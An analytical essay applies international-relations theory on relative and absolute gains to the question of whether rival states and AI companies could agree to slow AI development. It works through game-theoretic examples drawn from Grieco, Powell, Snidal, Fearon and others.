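# Relative gains in military and commercial AI competition

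## Relative and absolute gains, and how they change an agreement

Scholars of international relations have spent decades studying how two rivals can fail to agree on a common limit even when both would gain from it. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. Suppose rivals A and B are each developing AI systems as fast as they can. Both think haste is dangerous because it leaves too little time to test the systems, find their faults and learn how to control them, so both would be safer if both slowed down. They might still fail to agree on restraint, which here means a limit on how fast or how far anyone develops AI capabilities, whether one actor accepts it alone or several accept it together.

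A might expect B to promise a slowdown and then carry on in secret. Or A might trust B completely and still dislike the agreement. A cap on the computing power used for training, for example, would hurt a developer that relies on very large training runs more than one that gets good results from small ones. If A relies on large runs, the cap makes A safer but also lets B catch up.

An actor's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gets, regardless of what others get. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than a rival. An actor that cares only about absolute gains accepts any deal that leaves it better off than no deal would, but one that also cares about relative gains may reject such a deal because its rival would gain more.

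Companies may care less than states about relative gains in AI, because a company can tolerate a competitor that earns more, while a state may not be safe next to one that is much stronger. Companies might therefore accept a shared limit that governments could not. But some people expect whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work, to capture nearly all the gains. If they are right, a company has as much reason as an army to care who is ahead.

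### Cooperation without a common government

Writers on international relations use the word "anarchy" to mean the absence of a government above states, not chaos. Under anarchy, states have no way to guarantee that they will keep their promises. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that this condition has led to arms races and trade wars, but also to arms control and tariff truces. Anarchy alone therefore does not determine whether states cooperate, and theorists have long argued about what it makes states fear.

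In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz starts from states' need to survive. Nobody protects a state from attack, so it has to rely on its own strength, which can only be judged against the strength of other states. A state considering a joint venture therefore has to ask which side will gain more, since its partner could later use a larger share against it. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) used this argument to criticize theories of the time that were more hopeful about cooperation. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they care more about not falling behind than about gaining as much as they can. Such a state will refuse an arrangement, leave it or limit its own participation if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large.

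The hopeful theories came from Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984). Both accept that states have no government over them, and both see cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Their standard model of cheating is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a political scientist's post, gives a typical version in losses. If both players cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. Both therefore defect, and each loses 5 instead of 1, or 15 instead of 3 over three rounds.

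Repetition can also make cooperation possible, because a player can answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next. If the number of rounds is fixed, then in strict theory both players would cheat in the last one, and so in the one before it, and so on back to the start, so the end has to be uncertain or far off. Axelrod's best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that the other could shoot down a satellite in reply. This works only if both care enough about later rounds, a condition called the shadow of the future. Keohane showed that institutions help by setting rules that make clear what counts as a breach, providing information about who is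 keeping them, and creating regular dealings that give a state's reputation some value. An agreement on AI restraint would need much the same, beginning with a definition of the training runs it forbids and some means of detecting them.

Grieco objected that states may reject an agreement even when they are sure that everyone will keep it, though he did not deny that cheating matters.

### A formula for relative gains

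Grieco expressed the idea in a short formula:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

Here *V* is what a state gets from an agreement, *W* is what its partner gets, and *k* is the state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs. *U* is the agreement's utility to the state, or how much the state values it overall. The gap *W − V* is positive when the partner gets more, which lowers *U* by *k* for each unit of gap, and negative when the partner gets less, which raises *U*. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies.

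A small rearrangement makes the formula easier to use. Collecting the terms gives *U = (1 + k)V − kW*. Dividing by *1 + k* changes the units but not the order in which the state ranks outcomes, and leaves

*V − rW*, where *r = k/(1 + k)*

or, in words, own payoff minus *r* times the rival's payoff. The number *r* is the relative-gains weight. It runs from 0, where an actor does not mind a rival's gain at all, to 1, where only the difference between the two counts. A *k* of 1 gives an *r* of 0.5, a *k* of 9 gives 0.9, and *r* approaches 1 only as *k* grows without limit.

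Suppose a deal is worth 10 to A and 14 to B, and that without it each gets 0. A values the deal at 10 − 4*k*, which is negative when *k* exceeds 2.5 (an *r* above 0.71). A then refuses, although it would have gained 10. B accepts at any weight. If the same total of 24 is divided equally, there is no gap for *k* to multiply, and neither side refuses for any *r* below 1.

Both sides would accept a range of divisions between these two cases, and the range shrinks as *r* rises. At an *r* of 0.5, each side needs more than 8 of the 24. At 0.9, each needs more than about 11.4. At 1, no agreement is possible because neither side can benefit from a deal without the other losing by the same amount. An AI slowdown can't be divided this precisely. A six-month pause, a cap on computing power and a ban on particular capabilities would each affect a leader and a follower differently, and neither would know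 in advance how much of its position it was giving up. A rival with a high *r* would therefore find it hard to recognise the nearly equal bargain it needs.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in the formula. One is that it does not match Grieco's prose account. If a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60, the prose account implies that the state should refuse, since its partner gains more. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. It seems at least as reasonable to fault the prose account instead, because most people who mind a rival's gain will accept some inequality if their own gain is large enough, and the formula allows for that.

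The other, more serious fault is that Grieco left out the status quo, meaning what happens without a deal. Lieshout notes that a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, because the alternative is worse than any gap. In the example of 10 and 14, if each side loses 5 without a deal, say because an unrestrained race ends in accidents, A accepts the unequal deal until *k* passes 3.75 (an *r* of 0.79) instead of 2.5. If having no deal instead leaves A with 6 and B with 0, A refuses once *k* passes 0.4 (an *r* of 0.29). So of two developers that dislike a rival's gain equally, one may sign a proposal because it expects disaster without a deal, while the other refuses because it expects to win.

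### How an assurance game turns into a prisoner's dilemma

So far A has only had to accept or refuse. In a real slowdown, both sides must also keep deciding, month after month, whether to hold back. If both fear an accident more than they want a lead, they are playing an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

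Suppose two rivals each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the one that races gets 3. The lone racer gets less than 4 because one fast developer is enough for the danger to remain. A rival that is sure the other will slow down has no temptation to cheat, because it does best by slowing down too.

Now let both rivals mind each other's gains, and subtract *r* times the rival's payoff from each figure. These are the resulting values for A, and B's are the mirror image:

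| Outcome | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A races alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A slows down alone | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −3 |

Racing alone is worth 3 to A at every weight *r*, because B gets 0. Joint restraint is worth less to A as *r* rises, because B's payoff of 4 counts against it. The two are equal at an *r* of 0.25, which is a *k* of only one third. Above that point, A prefers to race whatever B does. Both sides would still rather slow down together than race together, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. At an *r* of 1, slowing down together and racing together are both worth 0. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no agreement can help both.

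The danger from AI is the same in every column of the table. An accident is equally likely whether *r* is 0 or 1, and the rivals know the same things about the technology. The columns differ only in how much each rival minds the other's success.

A rival defects when *r* exceeds the amount it gives up by defecting (here 1, the difference between 4 and 3) divided by the amount the other side loses (here 4). Tyssedal (2024), in *Concern with Relative Position and Productive Social Cooperation*, uses a stag hunt in which the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 4 and a deserted hunter gets 0. Tyssedal finds that this game always becomes a prisoner's dilemma if players put rank first and use absolute gains only to break ties, which is a strong assumption, as Tyssedal acknowledges. If players give rank a weight instead of strict priority, a hunter deserts only when *r* exceeds 0.6,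 because deserting means giving up 6 to make the other hunter lose 10.

The threshold is as low as 0.25 largely because the lone racer's payoff was set at 3. If that payoff is 2, because one reckless developer does more harm to everyone, itself included, the threshold doubles to 0.5. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from formal models, finding that relative gains matter much less when the original game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. Much therefore depends on how bad the rivals think it would be to win the race alone.

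Smaller weights on relative gains also make cooperation harder, even while the game remains an assurance game. Such a game requires some trust even at an *r* of 0, because a rival that slows down alone gets the worst result. With the payoffs in the table, A should slow down only if it believes there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will too. The required chance rises to 78% at an *r* of 0.1 and 92% at 0.2, and at 0.25 A would have to be certain. Rivals that care only a little about each other's gains may therefore still fail to cooperate, and to outsiders the failure would look like plain distrust.

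### Fear of cheating and fear of an unequal result

That resemblance is one reason people confuse the two obstacles. If A refuses to slow down, an observer cannot easily tell whether A expected B to cheat or expected B to keep its word and come out ahead. They need different remedies. Inspections, penalties and a longer time horizon all help against cheating, but they would not persuade A to accept the deal of 10 and 14 if its *k* is 3, since A already believes that B will deliver. Moving one unit from B to A would, because A values a division of 11 and 13 at 5. Better terms would not help if A expected B to break its promise entirely.

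The two obstacles also make each other worse. Suppose that A and B play the game in the table repeatedly, and that each will always race once it has caught the other racing. At an *r* of 0.5, a rival that cheats gains 1 at once (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). Restraint holds if the next round matters at least half as much to each rival as the present one. At an *r* of 0.75, the next round has to matter at least 80% as much. At an *r* of 1, no amount of patience is enough, because a rival that cheats loses nothing when both go back to racing. Axelrod's remedy can therefore still work when rivals care a fair amount about relative gains, but it requires more patience, and it fails at an *r* of 1.

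Fearon adds a third obstacle, bargaining. There are nearly always many possible agreements that both sides would prefer to none, and each side holds out for the version that suits it. A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to fight over the terms, since both will have to live with them for longer. A permanent treaty on AI could therefore be harder to conclude than a six-month pause.

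Fearon also doubts that relative gains often block agreement on their own. They do so only if the states cannot promise not to use today's gains to extract more later, and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. If A objects to getting 10 while the other side gets 14, for example, the two could settle on 12 each. Fearon complains that believers in the relative-gains problem have never explained when such a settlement should be out of reach. Grieco replied in a later essay that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. This doesn't really explain why bargaining would fail, but for AI an explanation is not hard to supply, because no one can know much about how far a particular limit will set back each side.

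Fearon concedes a good deal to the pessimists about agreements that change the future balance of power. Tit-for-tat assumes that the injured party can still retaliate, but such an agreement may leave that party too weak for its threat to matter when it needs it.

The post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* dismisses most of the old quarrel as a dispute over scholars' assumptions, which no observation of states could settle. It follows the political scientist Robert Powell, who attributes a state's concern with relative gains to how dangerous its surroundings are. If he is right, and this seems the most useful way to read the formula, then *r* depends on the situation rather than on the character of states or companies. The same two actors could have a low *r* on one issue and a high one on another, depending on what a gain would allow the winner to do to the loser.

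The rivals in AI are two leading states, the United States and China, and a handful of companies called frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level. Most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are some way behind. The frontier developers would have to carry out the shared slowdown, or "pacing", that people began to propose in 2026. The American companies have a common government that can enforce a contract between them or impose one limit on them all, but the two states have no government above them that could do the same.

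## When a rival's gain becomes a danger

If the relative-gains weight *r* depends on an actor's situation, a theory has to explain which features of the situation raise or lower it. Two 1991 articles in the *American Political Science Review* were attempts to do this. One examined what a rival can do with a gain, and the other examined the number of rivals.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) assumes that states want only absolute gains. It uses a simple game to link changes in the constraints states face to changes in their behaviour, including how much they seem to care about relative gains. Many of the differences between the hopeful and the pessimistic schools are special cases of this model.

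*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes that economists assume a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit, and use the market to explain why they behave differently. The scholars who argued over relative gains instead attributed different goals to states.

### How a gap today becomes coercion later

The logic needs two periods, illustrated here with invented numbers. In the first, A and B can sign the deal from the earlier example, which brings 10 to A and 14 to B, or get 0 each without it. Both then turn some of their gains into strength. *The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, explains this step for trade. A government can spend the wealth that trade creates on schools and parks or on weapons, so a state offered extremely bad terms may prefer not to trade because of what its partner could later do with the proceeds.

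In the second period, A and B each hold half of a prize worth 100, which could be territory, markets or a say over common rules. Either can attack. The winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses the same amount from the fighting itself, win or lose. If the two are equally strong, an attacker has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50 on average. It already has 50, so attacking would leave it worse off by the amount lost in the fighting.

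Suppose B's extra 4 from the deal raises its chance of victory to 0.7. An attack is then worth 70 minus B's losses from fighting, which is more than the 50 B already holds only if those losses are less than 20.

If fighting costs 30, B would get 40 by attacking and 50 by staying at peace, so its lead does not threaten A. A can work this out before signing. A gets 60 over the two periods if it signs (10 now and 50 later) and 50 if it refuses, so it signs. It has no reason to care that B got 14, and behaves as though its *r* were 0.

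If each side would lose only 10 by fighting, B does better by attacking, since that gives it 60. A would be left with 20, which is a 0.3 chance of 100 minus the loss from fighting. Signing would bring A 30 in all (10 now and 20 later), against 50 for refusing, so it refuses. A is trying to get as much as it can for itself over the two periods in both cases, and only the loss from fighting has changed, but an observer would conclude that A minds B's gain.

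B might not have to fight. With a cost of 10, any division that gives B between 60 and 80 leaves both sides at least as well off as a war would, so B can demand a bigger share. If B settles for 60, A keeps 40, and the 10 from the deal brings its total to 50, the same as without the deal. If B gets more than 60, A is worse off than if it had not signed.

In these figures, a 70% chance of 100 is worth 70. A government that dreads losing everything would want better odds than that before attacking, and would give up more to avoid being attacked.

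A could also ask for better terms at the start. Suppose each unit of the gap between the two gains adds 0.05 to the stronger side's chance of victory, so that a gap of 4 gives the 0.7 above. If B loses 10 by fighting, it gains from attacking only when its chance of victory is above 0.6, so a gap of 2 or less is safe. If B passes one unit to A, the deal becomes 11 and 13, nobody attacks, and both sides do better than they would without a deal. This supports Fearon's earlier complaint that states could often bargain the relative-gains problem away. However, B cannot keep its 14 and just promise not to use its lead, because it would gain at least 10 by breaking the promise and no government will hold it to its word.

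The example also differs from Grieco's formula, in which each unit of the gap harms the weaker side equally. Here the first two units do A no harm, but further ones can do it a great deal. States that make small trade deals for years without worrying about who gains more may therefore still refuse an AI agreement if they think the gap it opens could be large enough to use against them.

Even a deal that gives both sides equal gains can fail for this reason. Suppose both sides accept a limit that brings each of them 12, but a side that secretly breaks it ends up 4 ahead. If both keep the limit, neither has anything to fear. But a single breach by B would give it the 0.7 chance of victory, and if B then attacked, A might have no next round in which to retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* uses the example of the mafia to argue that a game is no longer a prisoner's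 dilemma if one player can kill the other.

How long a victory lasts also matters. Garfinkel and Syropoulos, two economists, report from earlier models that arming for leverage in negotiations can prevent war in the short run, but that peace is harder to keep if the winner of a war today also gains an advantage in later ones. The extreme case is a victory that eliminates the rival. In the example, if the winner takes the whole prize for five periods instead of one, B's average gain from attacking rises from 20 to 100, so attacking is worthwhile if B's losses from the fight are below 100. Competitors who believe that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and prevent them from catching up, would expect the winner to keep the prize almost indefinitely. They could then see even a fight with very large losses, or a very risky race,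 as worthwhile.

### The cost of staying armed

So far B's strength has been a by-product of a deal. In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states instead choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attack or take territory, and also influence how they settle disputed issues, so each side has a use for weapons even if war never comes. The two can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only within what Fearon calls the "war constraint", which requires that any arrangement leave both preferring peace to an attack.

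How much the states spend on arms affects how tight this constraint is. Suppose two evenly matched rivals share 100 a year, each spends 5 a year on arms, and both look ten years ahead. Peace is worth 45 a year to each, or 450 in all. A war now would give each an even chance of 100 a year with no rival left to arm against, which is worth 500 on average, minus the cost of fighting. Attacking is better than peace if the war costs less than 50, even though neither side has a lead. If each side spent only 2 a year on arms, attacking would be better only if the war cost less than 20.

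Buying weapons for deterrence thus makes peace less valuable to a state. This makes the state more dangerous to its rival, which must then arm more to deter it, and so peace becomes less valuable to the rival too. In the more familiar explanation of arms races, the security dilemma, states arm because, although they are content with what they have, they cannot be sure that others are. The loop Fearon describes does not depend on that uncertainty.

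For AI, this suggests that better information about a rival's intentions may not be enough to end a race. It also gives a reason for optimism, since a slowdown that let both sides spend less on racing would give each of them more to lose from a fight. This probably holds only up to a point, because if both sides cut back very far, a small secret effort could put one of them well ahead, and each would be more tempted to make it.

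### Whether the distinction is still needed

In 1994, three years after his article, Powell argued that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains, states may well care about relative gains, but how much they care is an outcome to be explained. In the two-period example, the losses from fighting and the effect of a gap on the odds of victory already explain when A signs and when it refuses, so adding a number for how much A minds B's gain would explain nothing further.

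The post rejects the distinction between absolute and relative gains, using an argument from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. Any good important enough to fight over can be divided, and one side's share can grow only if the other's shrinks, so all gains are relative. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border. The agreement confirmed a line that China had largely imposed, so China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. The post counts any goodwill that followed as a dividend, separate from the division.

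This argument works for a border but less well for AI safety. If a slowdown makes a catastrophic accident less likely, both sides are safer, and neither became safer by making the other less safe. Calling this shared benefit a dividend only renames what other writers call an absolute gain.

Powell's argument is stronger, but applying it requires knowing what each side would lose by fighting and how much a lead would change the odds of winning. Nobody knows either for AI. Until someone does, *r* remains a convenient summary of how dangerous an actor believes a rival's gain to be. A new weapon, a new defence or a change of government could raise or lower *r* within a year.

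### How the number of rivals changes the result

Snidal, also writing in 1991, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors but finds that they matter much less among more than two.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that there are *n* actors and that two of them sign a deal worth *g* to each. Each partner compares its own gain with the average gain of the other *n − 1* actors. Only one of those others, its partner, has gained anything, so the average is *g/(n − 1)*. The deal is therefore worth

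*g − r × g/(n − 1) = g(1 − r/(n − 1))*

to each partner. With two actors this is *g(1 − r)*, which falls to 0 when *r* is 1. With three actors, even partners that care only about their relative position value the deal at half of *g*, because each has gained on the third. With eleven, they value it at nine tenths of *g*.

Adding a third actor also makes unequal deals easier to accept. With only two rivals, A refuses a deal that gives it 10 and B 14 whenever *r* is above 0.71. If a third actor gains nothing from the same deal, A values it at 10 − 7*r*, which is at least 3 at any weight, so A accepts.

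The third actor gains nothing from the deal while the average of the other two rises, so it counts this as a loss. At an *r* of 1, that loss equals *g*. The third actor then has good reason to find a partner of its own or to break up the other two's partnership. Snidal suggests something similar, that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are the most central actors.

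### Restraint by some and restraint by all

A trade deal makes both partners stronger, but restraint has a cost, and this reverses the effect of numbers. Suppose that two of *n* actors accept a limit on AI development that costs each of them *c*, while the rest keep racing. For the moment, leave out any safety that the limit brings, as if the racers cancelled it. Each of the two loses *c*, and its only consolation is that its partner has lost *c* as well. Spread over the other *n − 1* actors, the partner's loss counts for little, and the limit is worth

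*−c(1 − r/(n − 1))*

to each of the two. The more outsiders there are, the closer this comes to the full cost.

Now suppose that all *n* actors accept the limit at the same cost *c*, and that each gains the same amount of safety, *s*. Everyone gets *s − c*, and so does the average of everyone else, so the value to each is

*(1 − r)(s − c)*

The number of actors no longer matters. At any *r* below 1, they all prefer universal restraint to a universal race, as long as the safety is worth more than what they give up for it. The table gives figures for an *r* of 0.8, which represents quite a hostile rivalry.

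| Number of actors | Two sign a deal worth 10 to each | Two accept a limit that costs each 10 | All accept a limit that costs each 10 and brings each safety worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | no outsiders | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | −8 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | −9 | 1 |

Having more competitors therefore makes it easier for two companies to share technology or sell to each other, but harder for them to slow down together while the others carry on. With three actors, the two that slow down count their loss as 6 each, and the one that races counts their slowdown as a gain of 8 for itself. The third column describes this partial slowdown, but people who expect restraint to become easier as AI rivals multiply are probably thinking of the second.

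The last column offers only limited reassurance. Universal restraint gives each actor a net benefit of 5 in absolute terms, but it is worth only 1 to each because its rivals' equal benefits count against it. A small increase in one actor's cost can therefore upset the agreement. If the limit costs A 11 while it costs everyone else 10, its value to A falls to 0, and at 12 A would prefer that everyone race. An actor that cared only about absolute gains would accept any cost below 15.

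Preferring universal restraint to a universal race also does not stop an actor from wanting to be the only one that races. Suppose that one racer is enough to destroy all the safety. If A races while everyone else holds back, it gets nothing directly, but each of its rivals has lost 10, which A values at 8. That is much better than the 1 it gets from keeping to the limit. The earlier threshold for defection applies here too, whatever the number of actors. When a single racer spoils the safety for everyone, an actor keeps to the limit willingly only if

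*r < 1 − c/s*

With a cost of 10 and safety worth 15, restraint holds without enforcement only if *r* is below one third. If the same safety cost only 3, the threshold would rise to 0.8. If some of the safety remained when one actor raced, that actor would keep it without restraining itself, so the temptation to race would be greater. At a high *r*, all the rivals might therefore vote for a common limit, and each might break it the next day unless someone enforced it. Restraint is most likely to hold without enforcement when it takes little sacrifice and adds a lot of safety, as with sharing information about dangerous faults. A long halt to training is a much harder case.

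### Objections to the two results

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated both results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Two assumptions in the calculation above are open to that charge. The partners gain equally, which removes the gap realists worry about, and each actor gives all the others the same weight.

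The assumption of equal gains does not matter much. The deal of 10 and 14 showed that the presence of a third actor can make an unequal deal acceptable. With six actors, even at an *r* of 1, A would refuse only if B gained more than five times as much as A.

The equal weights matter more. Suppose A fears B far more than anyone else and gives B 80% of its attention, however many other states there are. At an *r* of 1, A then values the deal of 10 and 14 at 10 − 0.8 × 14, or −1.2, and refuses it. Adding harmless states would not change that decision. Counting rivals is therefore useful only if each is weighted by the harm it could do. Many governments have AI programmes, but if the United States and China each watch mainly the other, they are close to the two-actor case, where the concern with relative gains is strongest.

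Grieco was less critical of Powell's model, which he called constructive, but he said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The two views differ most clearly on allies. Grieco's formula puts *k* above zero even for them, while the two-period example implies that rivals who would never find fighting worthwhile should not mind each other's gains. Evidence about how allies behave would resolve this better than another model could.

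The two views may be closer than they look, because war is only one way of using a lead. A stronger partner can also withhold technology, cut off supplies or insist on its own terms. War between allies may do the stronger side so much harm that no lead would make it worthwhile, but these measures usually harm it far less, so a modest lead may be enough. If "fighting" in the example includes such pressure, concern about relative gains between allies fits the model's logic quite well. This reading also lets the model apply to companies, which can start price wars, hire away a competitor's researchers or shut it out of a market.

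Mosher (2003) later challenged the reassuring result about numbers in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contending that it depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. Mosher objects in particular to treating the concern as one about absolute amounts of gain. The choice of measure matters when actors differ in size. If a state with a strength of 100 and a state with a strength of 10 each gain 5, the formula gives a gap of zero. But the larger state was ten times as strong as the smaller one and is now only seven times as strong. Its government would consider itself less safe if it judged its safety by that ratio.

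The same problem affects equal restraint. Suppose that a leading AI developer has 100 units of computing power, a follower has 50, and both agree to give up 20. The difference stays at 50, but the leader goes from having twice as much as the follower to having nearly 2.7 times as much. If each gives up a fifth instead, the leader still has twice as much, but its margin shrinks from 50 units to 40. No cut can preserve both the difference and the ratio. Each side can therefore correctly call a different cut equal, the leader the first and the follower the second. At a high *r*, where losing one more unit can turn acceptance into refusal, this disagreement could easily prevent a deal.

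### What to find out about a rivalry in AI

Whether a rival's gain in AI becomes a danger depends largely on whether the rival could use its lead to harm others before they caught up, without suffering losses it would find unacceptable. The answer may differ between a company that can take a competitor's customers and a state that can disable a competitor's defences. The danger also depends on how many rivals each actor seriously fears, rather than how many it has, and some actors may seriously fear only one.

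Judging any proposal for restraint then requires asking who would stay outside it and whether it would set back those inside equally, on a measure they all accept. A limit that covers every American company, for example, still does not cover Chinese ones.

If an AI lead cannot be used to do harm, *r* should be close to 0, and the number of rivals and the exact division of the burden should matter much less. Outsiders would still matter, because even an actor that doesn't care about its rank gains little by slowing down if someone else can cause the accident it fears.

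## The view that companies can accept restraint that military rivals cannot

People who expect AI companies to manage a shared slowdown, even if governments never could, point out that a company that loses ground to a competitor usually gets another chance, while a state that loses a war may not. They argue that commercial rivals mind each other's gains less than military rivals do, and that a company can respond after a rival breaks a promise instead of having to guard against it beforehand.

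### Surviving a betrayal

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asks what makes states cooperate when both would be better off holding back. He puts most weight on how much a state would lose if it kept a bargain and the other side broke it. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, while one that a single surprise could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

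His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Much of the argument about AI is also about whether a country can safely come second.

For Jervis, the best situation is one in which being cheated does a state little harm but a lasting breakdown of cooperation does it a lot. The state can then risk trusting the other side, and also has a reason to keep its own word. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, suggests that such situations are more common in economic affairs. States cooperate extensively in the world economy, even though it has no government over it either. A country whose partner breaks a trade deal loses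 some exports and can raise its own tariffs in reply, but if the partner secretly breaks a disarmament treaty, the country may find out too late to do anything. Lipson adds that cooperation on nuclear weapons became harder just when the two sides needed it most, as each grew more afraid of a first strike.

Lipson compared two kinds of dealings between states. Companies that share a government should find restraint even easier to accept than his comparison suggests, because they can sue each other. Their advantage over military rivals is smaller if their product could also serve as a weapon.

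### Why a company may mind a rival's gain less

In the earlier two-period example, A minded B's gain only when B could profitably use it to attack. The law rules out most kinds of attack between companies. A richer competitor can still apply commercial pressure, but it cannot seize another company's buildings or lock up its staff.

A company can also do well in second place. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a company entering a market late can benefit from the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers, wait until the regulations are clearer and adapt more easily to change. Some of the business research they cite finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, still base their analysis on the more pessimistic assumption that leading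 brings at least a moderate advantage. They also quote a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, but it is hard to imagine a defence ministry making one like it.

Markets can also grow, which territory generally cannot do. A company with 30% of a market worth 100 has sales of 30. If the market doubles while competitors reduce the company's share to 20%, its sales still rise by a third, to 40.

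Most markets also have more than two competitors, which by Snidal's result makes relative gains matter less. In the 1993 debate between Grieco and colleagues, Snidal proved that this result does not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticised.

Finally, a serious accident at one AI company could frighten customers away from all of them and bring strict regulation on the whole industry, so each company has some interest in its rivals' safety. The company responsible would also have to pay damages. But Askell and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents.

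These are all reasons to expect a lower relative-gains weight *r* between companies than between hostile states. But *r* is still above 0, because a competitor with more money can buy the chips or hire the people that a company needs.

### Five factors that favour cooperation between AI developers

Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps spending an acceptable amount on safety, security and the study of social effects, and is willing to delay a release that is not ready. The companies still compete in everything else. This is a smaller commitment than a general slowdown, but the incentives have the same structure.

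They name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs. The table illustrates each of these four with a change to the earlier assurance game, in which a company with an *r* of 0 would slow down only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example |
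|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Slowing down alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worse | 2 becomes 1 |

Any one of these changes lowers the confidence a company needs from two thirds to one half.

Customers may pay more for a safe product and less for an unsafe one, while lawsuits and fines from regulators reduce what a company gains by cutting corners. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect the same pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a system is.

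Their account also suggests that companies regulate themselves better with some help from the state. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Responsible Care is a similar programme in the American chemical industry, and observers generally consider it less successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose penalties.

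If the shared downside makes a joint race worse for each company than slowing down alone, but racing alone is still its favourite outcome, the companies are playing the game Jervis calls Chicken. A company that is sure its rival will race then does best to slow down, so each tries to convince the other that it will never stop. The company most afraid of an accident would be the easiest to exploit.

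Askell and colleagues also list "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions that people should correct. Correcting it would help companies that overestimate what a rival could do with a lead, but it would not reassure a company that really could be ruined by a rival's lead.

### The argument from cartels

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to hold back, for instance by selling less, charging more or staying out of each other's territory. Its members give up the chance to take customers from one another because they all earn more that way. Where cartels are illegal, no court will enforce the agreement, and members risk large fines if caught. In that respect they are worse off than states under anarchy, which have no government above them trying to break up their agreements. Yet some cartels last for years. If companies cared mainly about beating each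 other, governments would have less need for laws to stop them from cooperating.

Companies may not need to talk to each other to restrain competition. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, how companies can keep prices high just because each expects the others to punish a price cut. The punishment may be a return to normal competition or something harsher. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's ships. Punishment works only if it costs the price-cutter enough and the other companies find it worthwhile to carry out.

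A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, so the law protects it. Askell and colleagues observe that a race to the bottom on safety can hurt both companies and customers. If so, the public would benefit from companies being able to collude, which it normally has reason to fear. But Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of antitrust action may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety.

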